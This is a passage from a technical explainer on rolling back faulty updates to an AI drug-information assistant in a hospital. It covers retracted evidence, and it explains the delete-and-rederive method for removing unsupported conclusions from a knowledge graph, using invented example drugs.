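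Rollback also takes preparation. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old model without causing new problems, and the change to the system prompt limited the damage during that time. While the hospital restores its old version, it could have the assistant refer all questions about torvamine to a pharmacist. One person on duty should be able to start a rollback without the approvals that the release required, because an unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than a late one.

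With a graph, the team can often undo one change and keep the later ones. Restoring a neural network's earlier weights removes everything the network has learned since. The team can then retrain without the faulty data, but the result is a new candidate and needs its own review.

The hospital would also have to tell the nurses who received wrong answers, since they may still be acting on those answers. Georgetown Law asks whether and how OpenAI informed the people who had received harmful answers from the April update.

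### When the evidence is withdrawn

A change that was right to accept can later lose its support. If the journal retracts the torvamine trial, the hospital should search the provenance of every accepted change for that trial. Each change that relied on it returns to the review gate, where a reviewer decides whether the remaining evidence is good enough. During the review, the hospital should switch off any of these changes that could injure a patient. The hospital can't search a neural network this way, because the weights don't record what the network learned from each source. It would have to test the network's answers about torvamine or retrain the network without the retracted article.

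Deleting the link from the graph may not remove its effects. Many systems save the conclusions they infer, to avoid working them out again for every question. Let G be the accepted graph, L the link to delete, and Cn(G) the graph with all its conclusions, as in the consequence diff. If the system has saved Cn(G), deleting only L leaves

Cn(G) − {L}

but the correct result is

Cn(G − {L})

The first can contain conclusions that no longer have any support. For example, the system may have inferred from L that torvamine can replace zelpine, another invented Group B sedative. If it saved this conclusion as a separate entry, a pharmacist can still find it after somebody deletes L.

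Deleting every conclusion that depended on L would remove too much, because some may have other support. For instance, a separate trial might have shown that torvamine can replace zelpine. The system could count the supports for each conclusion and delete any conclusion that has none left, but that fails when conclusions support each other. Suppose the graph has a rule that if one drug can replace another, the reverse is also true. The system infers "zelpine can replace torvamine" from "torvamine can replace zelpine", and can then infer the first statement from the second. After L is gone, each statement still has one support, the other statement, so the system keeps both.

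A more reliable method is to delete everything that depended on L, directly or through other conclusions, and then add back whatever still follows from the remaining accepted links. Database designers call this *delete and rederive*. If no other evidence supports the two statements about zelpine, neither is added back.

Like MemoRepair, this method can find only the conclusions whose origin the system recorded. If an agent read the graph while it contained L and wrote "torvamine and zelpine are interchangeable" in its own memory without a source, somebody has to search that memory for both drugs and check each entry.
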